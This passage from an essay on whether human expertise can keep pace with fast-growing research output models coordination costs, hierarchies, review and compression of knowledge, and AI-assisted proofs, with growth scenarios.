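At the starting point, a team of 400 would produce nothing on balance, because coordination would cost as much as specialization gained.

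Becker and Murphy use the formula to explain why most pediatricians don't specialize in a single childhood disease. Parents often don't know what is wrong with a child, so if pediatricians did specialize this way, families would have to visit several doctors, who would then have to compare notes. But liver disease and cancer take so much knowledge to treat that specializing in them is worth the extra visits and coordination.

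Like Benjamin Jones's model, the formula implies that specialization increases as knowledge grows. At most 15 percent of doctors in the 19th century were specialists, compared with over 75 percent of American doctors by the late 20th century. But the formula implies this increase only if general knowledge makes specialization more rewarding. Becker and Murphy assume that it does, partly because their model could not otherwise explain the historical trend.

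### Where adding specialists stops helping

The same trade-off applies to understanding. Suppose every expert has a different specialty and can learn ten results in a year of full-time study. Each also has to spend 1 percent of her time, or about 20 minutes a week, keeping up with each of the other specialties. Together, *n* experts learn

10 × *n* × (1 − 0.01 × (*n* − 1)) results a year.

| Specialists | Time left for study | Results learned a year |
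|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 10 |
| 25 | 76% | 190 |
| 50 | 51% | 255 |
| 75 | 26% | 195 |
| 100 | 1% | 10 |

Going from 25 specialists to 50 raises total study time by only a third. Beyond about 50, each new specialist takes more study time from the others than she contributes, and 100 specialists learn no more than one person working alone. If each specialty takes up a fraction *c* of everyone's time, the best number of specialists is about 1 ÷ (2*c*), and they then spend half their time coordinating.

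This limits the number of specialties whose experts must all stay in touch, but not the number of experts in each. Adding a second expert to each of the 50 specialties would double the total to 510 results, if the two experts in each specialty needed no extra time to coordinate.

### Hierarchies and modules

The members of a group rarely all talk to one another. In 2000 the economist Luis Garicano published a model of a hierarchy in which people solve the common problems themselves and pass only the hard ones upward. The most knowledgeable people then spend no time on common problems, and the others don't have to learn to solve rare ones.

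In a hypothetical group of 180 specialists, each meets 500 problems a year, solves 90 percent of them and passes the other 50 to a more experienced colleague. If each of those takes the colleague two hours, a colleague who works 1,800 hours a year can help 18 specialists, so ten colleagues can help all 180. If the ten colleagues also solve 90 percent of the problems they receive, they pass 900 a year to the person at the top, who needs a full year of 1,800 hours to deal with them. The group cannot grow unless people at the lower levels learn to solve more problems or a second person joins the top, in which case the two may have to coordinate.

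Garicano and Hubbard, in *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, estimate from the earnings and organization of American lawyers that working in hierarchies increases the industry's production by at least 30 percent. This gain is useful but one-time, and it is measured in legal services rather than understanding.

People in a hierarchy also refer a problem to a manager only if they recognize it. In the car repair shop whose specialists don't talk to each other, neither mechanic would have a reason to ask a manager for help, because each repair succeeds.

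Another solution is to divide the work into *modules*, groups that outsiders deal with only through an *interface*, which states precisely what each group needs and delivers. The computer scientist David Parnas argued that programmers work best if they do not see the details of other people's parts. Brooks liked precise interfaces but thought it disastrous to rely on them being perfect. In one of his examples, a programmer slows down a rarely used function without knowing that a colleague's program relies on its speed. Twenty years later, Brooks conceded that Parnas had been right.

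In mathematics, the statement of a theorem can serve as an interface, since people can use the theorem without studying its proof. But they risk relying on a theorem whose proof is missing, as happened with the quasithin groups.

The next table compares three ways to organize 100 people, assuming each link still takes 1 percent of both people's time. The hierarchy has one head, nine group leaders and 90 specialists in groups of ten. The head and the leaders study no new results themselves. The modular group has ten teams of ten. Each person talks to everyone else on their team, and one representative of each team also talks to the other nine representatives.

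| | Links | Links of the busiest person | Results learned a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat group | 4,950 | 99 | 10 |
| Hierarchy | 99 | 11 | 891 |
| Modules | 495 | 18 | 901 |

The small difference between the hierarchy and the modules depends on the chosen numbers, but both do far better than the flat group. With 1,000 people in 100 teams, though, a representative who had to talk to every other team would have 108 links, and maintaining them would take more than full-time work. If each team needed to deal with only nine others, 1,000 people could learn ten times as much as 100. Modules therefore work at large scale only if the subject divides into parts with few connections between them.

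### How 3,000 physicists sign a paper

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, combines small teams with several layers of review. CMS, one of its large experiments, has about 3,000 scientists. Symmetry's *Behind the scenes of the CMS experiment's 1000th paper* explains that every paper carries all their names because everyone helps build and run the experiment. A group of 3,000 people can form about 4.5 million pairs, but a much smaller group carries out each analysis.

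In 2011, CMS described how such a group gets a paper approved.

1. The group proposes an analysis to the coordinators of a working group, such as the one that studies the Higgs boson.
2. When the analysis is well advanced, the group presents it at a meeting. Any member of the collaboration can read the documents at least a week in advance.
3. A committee, usually of three people, questions the group and takes over supervision.
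4. The group presents the finished analysis for approval by the collaboration, whose members have had two weeks to read it.
5. Everyone who will sign the paper can comment on a draft.
6. The authors and the committee go through the final text, and the publication committee sends it to a journal, which arranges its own peer review.

In one group at CERN, volunteers read the draft, present it to their colleagues and combine the comments into a single review, so not everyone has to read every draft, according to CERN's *CMG Journal Club procedure for institutional CWR reviews*. ATLAS, a large experiment there, has a similar process. *A continuous integration and web framework* (Araque Espinosa, Baldi Levcovitz and colleagues, 2020) explains that ATLAS circulates each draft to the whole collaboration twice, and its spokesperson or a delegate gives the final approval.

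If 300 people each spent three hours on a CMS draft, that would take 900 hours, or half a working year. If all 3,000 did, it would take five working years. But the review can find problems that specialists miss. CMS's thousandth paper reported a rare process that produces three heavy particles at once. Colleagues outside the specialty misread the results in a way the authors had not considered, so they rewrote it. The final stage of review took about four months, out of more than three years of work.

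A long author list does not show how many people understand a paper. Members start signing CMS papers a year after they join and stop a year after they leave, so some authors may have had no part in the analysis.

### What studies of team size show

Research teams have grown despite the effort of coordinating them. Between 1955 and 2000, the average number of authors on a science or engineering paper rose from 1.9 to 3.5. Even in mathematics, where few people need to share expensive equipment, the share of papers with more than one author rose from 19 to 57 percent. By 2000 the average team-written paper in science and engineering received 2.1 times as many citations as a solo paper, up from 1.7 times in 1955. Team papers still received fewer citations per author than solo papers, although people who write in teams may spend less time on each paper.

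Citations don't reveal whether a paper changed the direction of research or extended existing work. Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, tried to tell the difference in a study of more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. Their measure, in the form researchers now commonly use, is

disruption index = (*F* − *J*) ÷ (*F* + *J* + *R*),

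where *F* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *J* is the number that cite it together with at least one of them, and *R* is the number that cite only the references. If 60 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite it jointly with its references and 20 cite only the references, the index is 0.4. A high value suggests that the paper replaced the work it built on.

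The measured disruption of papers fell by 70 percent as teams grew from one member to fifty. Nearly two-thirds of that drop remained when Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same scientist in teams of different sizes. They also found that unusual combinations of ideas became more common as teams grew to eight or ten members, then less common in larger teams. This suggests that a few people with broad experience may connect distant ideas more easily than many specialists.

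In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, Huang and Xie (2026) object that the index depends on the length of the reference list. When a paper has more references, anyone who cites it is more likely to cite one of them too, which moves citations from *F* to *J*. Larger teams cite more references, so they score lower. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references until large teams' lists were as short as those of solo authors, disruption rose with team size. It also rose under a new measure that compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the scores.

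Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) defend the original finding in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*. They show that a reference with fewer than half as many citations as the paper citing it can never produce a negative score under the new measure. A long list of rarely cited references therefore makes almost any highly cited paper look disruptive. Of 511 Nobel Prize-winning papers, 107 had a negative score on the original index, and 106 of those had a positive score on the new measure. Among papers with equally long reference lists, those by teams were still more likely than those by solo authors to rank among the 5 percent least disruptive.

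That comparison is good evidence that large teams more often write papers that strongly extend earlier work, but it does not show that small teams write more of the most disruptive papers. Lin, Li and Wu (2025) had earlier defended the claim that larger teams are less disruptive in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, attributing opposite findings to counting citations for only five years. But Huang and Xie found that, after they adjusted the references, disruption also rose with team size when citations were counted over 30 years. The dispute remains open, and neither side measured how much time teams spend coordinating.

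### How AI could lower the cost

A specialist with an AI model can ask it about a neighboring field instead of interrupting a colleague, or do a task that she would once have handed to someone else. If she can do the work alone, she doesn't have to coordinate with anyone. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) describes an experiment at Procter & Gamble in which individuals with AI did as well on innovation tasks as teams without it.

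Bianchini and Coroama (2026), in *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, studied 117,211 papers in *PLOS ONE*, a journal that lists what each author did. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, fewer authors shared each task than expected from earlier trends. Each author also did fewer kinds of work, with less overlap between coauthors. These changes occurred mainly in new teams, while people who had worked together before mostly divided their work as before.

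Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, found a similar division of tasks within papers, although individual scientists worked in more fields. In 2025, 35.5 percent of authors published in a field new to them, up from 30.4 percent in 2022. Teams may also be getting slightly smaller. In one matched comparison in *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?* (2026), papers with stronger signs of AI-assisted writing averaged 5.81 authors, compared with 6.07 for the others. None of these studies shows that AI caused the changes.

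Less overlap can also mean that fewer coauthors understand each part of the work. If two coauthors used to analyze the data together and one now does it with a model's help, they save time on meetings, but only one of them can explain the analysis.

People still have to check and combine the work. *Impacts of Generative AI on Agile Teams' Productivity* (2026) reports that software teams using AI spent less time writing code together and more time reviewing and integrating it. Researchers who use AI may also build less on one another's work. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an analysis of 67.9 million papers in which scientists who used AI published 67 percent more papers, but papers that cited the same AI research cited each other 24 percent less often. The analysis included older machine-learning methods as well as chatbots, so it is only indirect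 evidence about today's AI models.

The specialists in the example spend 1 percent of their time on each of the other specialties. If AI cut that to 0.5 percent, the best number of specialties would double to about 100, and together the specialists would learn 505 results a year instead of 255. Cutting the time to 0.1 percent would allow about 500 specialties and 2,505 results. But even if coordination took no time, each expert would learn only ten results a year.

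## Compressing knowledge into theories, textbooks and reviews

Experts often don't have to learn results one at a time, so an expert who learns ten a year need not fall hopelessly behind. If 1,000 results follow from one idea, she can learn the idea and work out each result when she needs it. This argument is harder to answer than an appeal to better teamwork, because compression lets experts cover more in every hour of study.

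### Four kinds of compression

In the early 19th century, physicists knew many separate facts about electricity and magnetism. Charged objects attract or repel each other, a current deflects a compass needle, and a magnet moving through a coil produces a current. James Clerk Maxwell brought these facts together in the 1860s in a theory that physicists now write as four equations. The equations also imply things he had not put in. They contain two constants, ε₀ and μ₀, that people can measure with charged plates and coils of wire, and they predict waves that travel at

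speed = 1 ÷ √(ε₀ × μ₀) = about 300,000 kilometers a second.

That is the speed of light. Light is such a wave, so much of optics became part of electromagnetism.

Learning a theory takes time, and so does deriving its consequences. Suppose a theory takes 200 hours to learn and cuts the time for each fact from an hour to ten minutes. Someone who needs 1,000 facts then spends 367 hours instead of 1,000, but someone who needs only 50 spends 208 hours instead of 50. The theory saves time only for people who need more than 240 facts. Theories also leave out particulars. An engineer can't work out from Maxwell's equations alone how strongly a certain alloy can be magnetized.

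Textbooks save time by leaving out superseded work. Chemists in the 18th century thought that burning objects released a substance called phlogiston. Students now learn that burning uses up oxygen, and most never study the older theory or learn why chemists believed it and then gave it up. Textbooks also drop methods that still work, such as extracting square roots by hand. In a strict count, this lowers the understood share, because the method remains verified but fewer people can explain it.

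A systematic review can pool many trials into one estimate. Suppose 12 equally large trials each find that a drug spares 10 in every 100 patients a transfusion, with a margin of error of 14. No single trial rules out the possibility that the drug does nothing. Pooling them divides the margin by √12, or about 3.5, which gives an estimate of 10 plus or minus 4. A doctor who reads the review learns that the drug has an effect, which no single trial showed. But the average can hide differences between patients. If half the patients are older, and the drug spares 20 in every 100 of them a transfusion but does nothing for the younger half, the average of 10 is wrong for both groups.

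A shorter proof can be more general than a long one. Adding the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time takes 99 steps. Pairing 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on gives 50 pairs that each total 101, for a sum of 5,050, and the same method works for any such list. Sometimes, though, a proof is shorter only because some of the work is done elsewhere. A three-page proof may rely on 300 pages of definitions that the reader has already studied, or it may show that a solution exists without the longer proof's instructions for finding it.

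These methods leave people with different kinds of understanding. A physicist who knows Maxwell's equations can derive a particular fact from them and defend it. A doctor who has read only the review can defend the pooled estimate, but she may not know how any one trial selected its patients. She understands one new result rather than the 12 it combines, though that may be all she needs.

### What reviews do to the papers they cover

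If people read a review in place of the papers it covers, those papers should be cited less after the review appears. McMahan and McFarland (2021) tested this in *Creative Destruction* with 5.9 million articles published in 1,155 journals between 1990 and 2016. The only reviews they counted were articles in the Annual Reviews journals, whose editors invite experts to summarize a field.

Most papers lose citations as they age, so the analysis modeled each article's normal rise and decline. It also accounted for how often authors cited an article alongside reviewed work, since reviews may pick topics that are already changing. In the model's baseline case, an article's first citation in a review reduced its citations by about 11 percent in every later year. The effect varied widely. The median reviewed article lost nearly 40 percent for each review that cited it, while about 30 percent of reviewed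 articles gained citations.

McMahan and McFarland also examined which papers later authors cited together. Topics that attracted a review tended to consist of small clusters of papers with few links between them. After the review, attention shifted to a few papers that connected the clusters. When they compared about 6,500 reviews with similar articles from other journals, the shift remained, but it was only about a tenth of a standard deviation.

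So researchers seem to use reviews as substitutes, at least in their reference lists, but the data don't show what they read. McMahan and McFarland argue that the simplified picture suppresses many of a field's core disputes, which a newcomer may need to know to criticize its results. According to a summary of the study on the LSE Impact Blog, reviews also shape new fields from their authors' point of view, but it is hard to imagine making sense of growing knowledge without reviews.

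The same data give a rough idea of how many papers a review covers. Annual Reviews cited 509,325 of the articles at least once. Divided among 6,500 reviews, that is about 78 articles each, compared with an average of about 12 trials in a Cochrane review. The figure may be lower, because the comparison may have left out some reviews. Annual Reviews never cited the other 91 percent, even though those articles came from the journals its reviews cite most. Other journals publish reviews too, so more of the literature has been summarized than this suggests.

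Reviews also go out of date. *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date* (2007) followed 100 reviews of medical treatments from 1995 to 2005. In the results quoted by Trip Database (2007), the median review lasted 5.5 years before substantive new evidence appeared. Such evidence already existed at publication for 7 percent of the reviews and within two years for 23 percent.

Some authors promise to keep updating their work as a *living* review. *The life and death of living systematic reviews* (2023) found that these reviews had a median of two versions. Of the 19 that had an update schedule and had been updated at least once, eight had gone more than three times the planned interval without a new version. But *A Surveillance System to Assess the Need for Updating Systematic Reviews* found that about 70 percent of 24 regularly monitored reviews were a low priority for updating.

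Faster research would make reviews go out of date sooner. If the evidence on a question grows by 6 percent a year, it grows by 38 percent in 5.5 years. If it doubled every year, it would grow by 38 percent in 5.5 months. Reviewers would have to revise every review about twice a year to keep it as current as reviews were in 2007.

### The unpaid work of explaining

Olah and Carter (2017), in *Research Debt*, use the term *interpretive labor* for the effort that goes into explaining an idea and understanding it. If an author does more of this work, each reader can do less. The total is

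effort = *a* + *b* × *N*,

where *a* is the time the author spends explaining, *b* is the time each reader needs and *N* is the number of readers. Suppose a good explanation takes 500 hours to write and cuts the reading time from 20 hours to five. With 1,000 readers it saves 15,000 hours, and it pays for itself with 34. But if a community needs only two experts on a result, the explanation saves 30 hours and costs 500.

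Explaining a single result well is therefore worthwhile for famous theorems and anything students must learn, but rarely for a specialized result that only two people will ever study. Machines could produce a great many such specialized results, and compression helps with those only if one explanation covers many of them.

When researchers skip explaining their ideas, the field accumulates what Olah and Carter call *research debt*. They argue that refining an idea can take as much effort and understanding as discovering it, so a field cannot leave the work to less skilled people, or to a single textbook author, who would have too much to cover. They say many researchers would like to do this work, but it offers no clear career path because colleagues don't regard it as a real contribution.

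Distill, an online journal for well-explained research, tried to earn recognition for people who write explanations. Its volunteer editors suspended it in 2021 because they were burned out. They had often spent 50 hours or more improving a single early article. Distill (2021) concludes that the lack of a journal had not been the main obstacle to good explanations. They were scarce because they required so much effort and an unusual combination of scientific and design skills.

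Credit for a theorem can also discourage people from explaining it. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, recalls announcing what he considers his best theorem on the last slide of a talk, without writing down the proof. He hoped a younger mathematician would develop it, but came to think that claiming the result had removed the incentive for anyone to write it up. A machine that proves a theorem first could have the same effect. Ng (2026), in *On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs*, proposes changing what mathematicians get credit for, so that their job becomes improving human understanding of mathematics.

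Compression also tends to come late. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, points out that Newton could connect the motions of the planets to mechanics on Earth only because Kepler had already found accurate laws for those motions. Kepler had needed Tycho Brahe's decades of observations. Until someone finds the unifying idea, people have to work with the separate results.

### Seven pages rewritten in two

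In 2015 the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer presented two open problems at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing. He had worked on them himself and later passed them to others, but nobody sent him a solution. *Even more on AI and math* (2026), a post in his newsletter AI Fails, describes what happened when he received one.

His colleague Ryan O'Donnell, who works in a different area, had given the first problem to OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and suggested that it try to prove the problem NP-hard. That would mean there is probably no efficient method that can solve every case. The model ran for nearly an hour and produced a proof on the first attempt.

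The proof was more than seven pages long. Conitzer found it well written on the surface, but he had trouble seeing the intuition behind it or keeping all its notation in his head. He and O'Donnell had the AI search the proof for faults, partly by checking many examples, and it found none. Conitzer believed the proof was probably correct but still decided it would be easier to prove the result himself.

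He succeeded in two pages, and his theorem was slightly stronger. Knowing which answer to aim for helped, and he may have picked up some intuition from the AI's attempt. He suspected that the model had continued through complications that would have made most mathematicians look for a simpler route. The rewriting took him "quite a while", and he fell behind on other work.

This is a single case, and few people were better placed than Conitzer to find a short proof. He had cared about the problem for over a decade, and he doubts he could have solved it without having spent a lot of time proving related results earlier. A researcher who had always relied on AI for such proofs might lack that experience. Conitzer concludes that keeping up with AI may take more human mathematicians, or a larger academic world, but he sees no prospect of rapid growth. He also suggests training AI to write proofs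 that people can follow more easily.

### Machines that shorten proofs

AI can already shorten formal proofs. In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do this in Lean. A simple program first deletes steps that do nothing. The model then proposes many shorter versions, Lean rejects the incorrect ones, and the process starts again from the shortest correct one. The average proof shrank from 334 tokens to 75 on one set of competition problems, and from 1,468 to 811 on a harder set. Longer proofs, which people most need help with, were generally harder to shorten.

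AI-written proofs also contain more avoidable repetition than human ones. Aryal compared 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics with Mathlib, Lean's shared library. One of his measures is how much shorter a proof could be if its author proved each repeated piece once and reused it. OpenAI's proofs achieved 31 percent of that possible reduction, while Mathlib's achieved 73 percent. Among proofs without automated steps, the figures were 55 and 86 percent.

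This slack can be removed only once. *Mathematical Knowledge Bases as Grammar-Compressed Proof Terms* (2025) applied automatic compression to part of Metamath, a proof library that people had already organized well, and shrank it by just 7 percent.

A shorter text is not always quicker to understand either, as the two editions of the Riemann proof suggest. *Proof-Refactor* (2026) describes a system that looks for reusable steps in a proof, turns them into separate lemmas and rewrites the proof to use them, rather than trying to minimize its length. The system's clearest gains included better structure and readability.

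AI can also help write guides and textbooks, as it did with Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann proof. There is little evidence so far on how much time such texts save experts. The blogger dynomight (2026), in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, estimates that AI makes him about 50 percent more productive at mathematics, although it can often do in minutes what would take him hours. He thinks having to understand the work limits his speed, but that people could still go much faster than they do now.

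### Results with no short explanation

Some information cannot be compressed by any method. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 zeros and ones but fewer than 2⁹⁰⁰ strings of under 900 digits to describe them, so fewer than one in 2¹⁰⁰ can be shortened by more than a tenth. Although proofs are not random strings, some true statements may have no short proof.

Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compression is all you need* that people have mostly explored the part of mathematics that compresses. They compare definitions to decimal notation, in which a million takes seven digits instead of a million tally marks. Entries in Mathlib stay about equally long as layers of definitions build up, because they refer to earlier entries. If they were written out in basic terms, their length would roughly double with each extra layer, and the longest would take about 10¹⁰⁴ terms.

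This compression saves less learning time than its size suggests, although it looks like the exponential compression that experts would need. An entry that stands for 10¹⁰⁴ terms is still one result, and a reader has to learn the layers beneath it, which can number about 300.

It is also unclear whether machines will stay in the compressible part of mathematics. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) argues that they must, because even an AI system a billion times faster than people could not handle a proof with 10¹⁰⁰ steps. That limit still leaves a wide range of proofs short enough for a machine but too long for any person. Conitzer's seven pages suggest that a machine may also miss a short argument when one exists.

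Some fields are also harder to compress than others. According to the same paper, reusable lemmas seem harder to achieve in analysis, which studies limits and continuous change, than in algebra. The contrast can be greater outside mathematics. A few equations cover most of electromagnetism, but a pharmacologist who knows one drug's side effects can rarely derive another's. If one idea replaced 1,000 results in half of all fields and compression did nothing in the other half, total learning time would fall by only about half.

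### How fast compression would have to grow

To hold the flow share steady once experts have no spare capacity, compression must make up the difference between the growth of output and the growth in the number of experts:

compression growth factor = output growth factor ÷ expert growth factor.

The table assumes that the number of experts grows by 3 percent a year and that an average result takes 180 hours to learn at the start.

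| Growth in verified results per year | Compression growth needed per year | Average learning time per result after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (like the literature since 1952) | 2% | 149 hours |
| 40% (like recent arXiv submissions) | 36% | 8.4 hours |
| Doubling | 94% | 14 minutes |
| Fivefold | 385% | Under a tenth of a second |

Textbooks, reviews and better theories could plausibly supply the 2 percent in the first row. The 14 minutes in the third row would also be possible if each idea that takes 180 hours to learn covered about 760 results, but ten years later each such idea would have to cover about 580,000. A few theories in physics may cover that many, but the average idea across all fields would have to do the same, and the number would have to keep nearly doubling every year.

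If output doubled every year, a one-time improvement in how quickly people learn results would offset the growth for only a few years. Making every result 4.5 times quicker to learn, which matches the reduction in length for the easier competition proofs, would offset a little over two years of growth. Even a 220-fold improvement, which matches the reduction in the Riemann proof, would offset only about eight years.

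The requirement would be lower if many machine results were variants of one another, or if Kang and colleagues are right that knowledge grows far more slowly than the number of papers. Machines could also do some of the compressing, using the same computing power that produces results to search for theories that unify them. Most of the gains measured so far come from removing redundancy within proofs, and they end once the redundancy is gone.

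## Whether any division of labor keeps the share from shrinking

Compression is only one way to raise the number of results people can understand. A field could also train more experts, free more of their time for study and cut their meetings, all at once. One formula combines these changes. For the results verified in a single year,

understood share = min(1, *N* × *a* × *t* × (1 − *c*) × *q* ÷ (*r* × *K*)).

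| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | Number of experts | 100 |
| *a* | Absorption rate: results an expert can learn in a year of full-time study | 10 |
| *t* | Fraction of working time experts spend on understanding results | 0.2 |
| *c* | Fraction of that time they lose to coordination | 0.5 |
| *q* | Compression factor: how many times as many results an hour of study covers as at the start | 1 |
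| *r* | Redundancy: how many people must understand each result | 2 |
| *K* | New verified results in the year | 100 |

In the example, 100 experts could learn 1,000 results in a year if they did nothing else. They spend a fifth of their time learning results and lose half of that time to coordination, so they can learn only 100. Two experts must understand each result, so they cover 50 of the 100 new results, or 50 percent. The "min" keeps the share from exceeding 100 percent when experts could cover more results than are produced.

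Dividing one year's share by the previous year's shows how it changes, because everything that stays the same cancels out. If *t*, *c* and *r* are constant and experts have no spare capacity, then

growth factor of the share = growth factors of *N*, *a* and *q* multiplied together ÷ growth factor of *K*.

If the number of experts grows by 4 percent a year and nothing else changes, the share holds steady only if output grows by 4 percent a year too.

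### Four rates of growth

Output has been growing faster than that. In *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?*, Contaldi (2026) found that submissions to arXiv grew by about 9 percent a year for three decades. In the first nine months of 2026, submissions were 30 percent higher than a year earlier. Between September 2024 and September 2026, arXiv's growth was close to 41 percent a year, a rate that doubles output every two years. These figures count papers, not verified results, so they only suggest what a plausible rate might be.

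The fastest scenario assumes that results grow as fast as computing power, tripling every year. Epoch AI writes that growth in training compute and data center size appears set to continue through 2030.

| Growth in new results | Starting share left after 5 years | After 10 years | Time for the share to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% a year | 79% | 63% | 15 years |
| 30% a year | 33% | 11% | 3.1 years |
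| Doubling every two years | 22% | 4.6% | 2.3 years |
| Tripling every year | 0.50% | 0.0025% | 8 months |

All four rows assume that the number of experts grows 4 percent a year, which multiplies it by 1.48 in ten years. In the third row, output doubles every two years and grows 32-fold in that time, so the share falls to 1.48 ÷ 32, or 4.6 percent, of its starting value. A field that began with a share of 50 percent would end the decade at 2.3 percent, even though its experts would understand 48 percent more results a year than at the start. Output that triples every year grows 59,049-fold over the same decade.

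### Gains that come only once

Three of the terms have limits. Experts can't spend more than all their time on understanding, so raising *t* from 0.2 to its maximum of 1 multiplies capacity by only five. Lowering *c* from 0.5 to zero doubles it. The number of experts might rise tenfold, but that is a generous estimate, since if every country matched South Korea's rate of researchers, the number would rise only about eightfold. Redundancy can fall only so far, because at least one person has to understand each result.

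If a change multiplies capacity by *m*, growing output uses up the gain in

ln *m* ÷ ln(growth factor of *K*) years.

| Gain in capacity | Delay if output doubles every two years | Delay if output triples every year |
|---|---|---|
| No time lost to coordination (2-fold) | 2.0 years | 0.6 years |
| Better explanations (3-fold) | 3.2 years | 1.0 year |
| All working time spent on understanding (5-fold) | 4.6 years | 1.5 years |
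| Ten times as many experts (10-fold) | 6.6 years | 2.1 years |
| All four together (300-fold) | 16.5 years | 5.2 years |

The gains multiply together, while the delays add up. The table leaves out the usual 4 percent annual growth in experts because that growth would itself produce the tenfold rise, which would take 59 years.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses the photocopier to explain why most inventions speed up research only once. The Xerox 914, released in 1959, saved researchers trips to the library, and Xerox's own engineers could use it while designing better copiers. But a better copier did little to speed up work on the next one, so the effect soon died out.

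*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about automatic checking. In its model, people have to specify whatever is new in a project and review whatever a computer can't check, and both tasks grow in proportion to the project's size. Suppose specifying takes 20 percent of the hours the project would once have taken, and reviewing takes 30 percent. A 1,000-hour project then needs 500 hours from people. Perfect automatic checking would cut that to 200, but a project ten times as large would still need 2,000.

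### Training experts and freeing their time

Training more experts is the most obvious arrangement, but AI may make it harder. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models a closely related problem, in which people must check machines' work. People's capacity to check is their time multiplied by their experience, while machine labor grows with computing power. Junior staff gain experience by doing routine work, so companies that automate this work also stop training their future experts. Catalini and colleagues call this the Missing Junior Loop.

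A profession of 1,000 people with 40-year careers needs 25 newcomers a year to stay the same size. If automation halved that intake, the profession would shrink to 750 people in 20 years and 500 in 40. But AI could also bring experts into the profession sooner. Catalini and colleagues expect that practice on simulated tasks could shorten the time it takes to master a skill.

They treat checking rather than understanding as the scarce resource. That fits much office work, where nobody can quickly tell whether an agent did the right thing. It fits formal mathematics less well, because Lean can check a proof in hours that people may need years to understand.

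Moving researchers from producing results to understanding them would work faster than training new ones. Heidari and Mohseni want funders to pay for work that explains, replicates and teaches what AI has found. They also want universities to judge researchers by a few works each researcher chooses, and to give more credit for reviews, textbooks and teaching.

When people produced all the results, this arrangement could always restore the share. Suppose a researcher working full-time can produce two results a year or learn ten, and two people must understand each result. Leaving coordination aside, researchers who spend two-sevenths of their time studying can cover everything they produce in the rest. If they fall behind, they can study more and produce less. But machines don't slow down when people stop producing, so moving researchers from production to study now raises the capacity to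 understand results at most fivefold in this example and barely reduces total output.

Understanding each result would also be expensive. Two experts spending 180 hours each, at $50 an hour, would cost $18,000. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates very roughly that each result OpenAI released in October took $100 to $1,000 of computing. The model succeeded on 372 of about 4,000 problems, so if its failures cost as much as its successes, each success cost about $1,100 to $11,000. Understanding a result would therefore cost about two to 17 times as much as producing it, and the price of computing is falling.

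### Narrower specialties

If experts specialize further, each needs less background for the next result. Suppose an average result takes 180 hours to learn, 120 for the background and 60 for the result itself. A specialist who already knows the background can learn three results in the time one used to take. Narrowing her field further saves no more time, because each result still takes 60 hours, and it means she needs more colleagues to connect her results with theirs.

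In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, a leading prize in mathematics, signed a declaration criticizing the use of AI in their subject. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He expects it may take "a village of mathematicians" to understand what an AI system produces. He doesn't see this as a defect, because the classification of finite simple groups is already more than any one person can fully absorb.

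Nguyen is right that a group can understand such a proof, but the number of groups is limited. If a village is 100 people who spend half a year on one result, the world's 12 million researchers, doing nothing else, could handle 240,000 results a year. Starting from 372 a year and tripling annually, output would pass that number in about six years. Most results need far fewer people, which would delay that point but not prevent it.

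Software could help specialists coordinate. *A Software Infrastructure Proposal for Mathematical Research with AI Agents* (Cosme Llópez, 2026) describes a shared workspace that records who did what and gives every message, proof and document a permanent address. It would also link the formal libraries of different groups and detect when two of them have formalized the same theorem. The shared record would lower *c*, and matching theorems across libraries would remove duplicates from *K*.

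The same tools also make it easier to produce results. With an existing platform and a couple of nights' work, agents formalized everything in a bachelor's thesis and part of a separate paper. Cosme Llópez and the student who wrote the thesis have not yet checked these formalizations in detail.

### Layers of synthesizers

In another arrangement, some experts read new results and write digests, others read those digests and write broader ones, and so on. Suppose a field has 10,000 results, each person reads ten texts, and a digest takes as long to study as one result.

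| Layer | What people read | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 results | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 digests | 100 |
| 3 | 100 broader digests | 10 |
| 4 | 10 overviews | 1 |

The person at the top gets an overview of the whole field after reading ten texts, so this is a good way to find integrators. But the field still needs 1,000 people in the first layer, the upper layers add 11 percent to the work, and every layer has to double if output doubles.

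Capacity rises only if machines do the reading in the first layer. The field then needs 111 people instead of 1,111, a tenfold reduction that lasts 6.6 or 2.1 years in the two fast scenarios. After that, machines have to take over another layer. If output tripled every year while the number of experts grew by 4 percent, machines would need to take over about five layers within ten years. People would then be reading digests that machines had condensed several times, and few could defend any given result against an objection.

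Machine-written digests can also repeat the errors in machine-written papers. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) models a community in which writing gets easier while readers' attention stays fixed. Readers save attention by relying on reputation, so they stop reading unknown authors and stop checking established ones. AI summaries can restore a correct consensus, but only while the proportion of AI-written papers stays below a threshold, because papers written with the same AI share its mistakes. An AI reviewer that favors papers agreeing with its own answer lowers the threshold, since it filters out dissenting work that could correct it.

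### Holding results back

The last arrangement acts on *K* instead of on people. If a field published only as many results as its experts could understand, the share of published results that people understood would stay at 100 percent. But if output doubled every two years, after ten years the field would be publishing 4.6 percent of each year's results. People would understand the same share of all machine-verified results, published or not, as they would without the limit.

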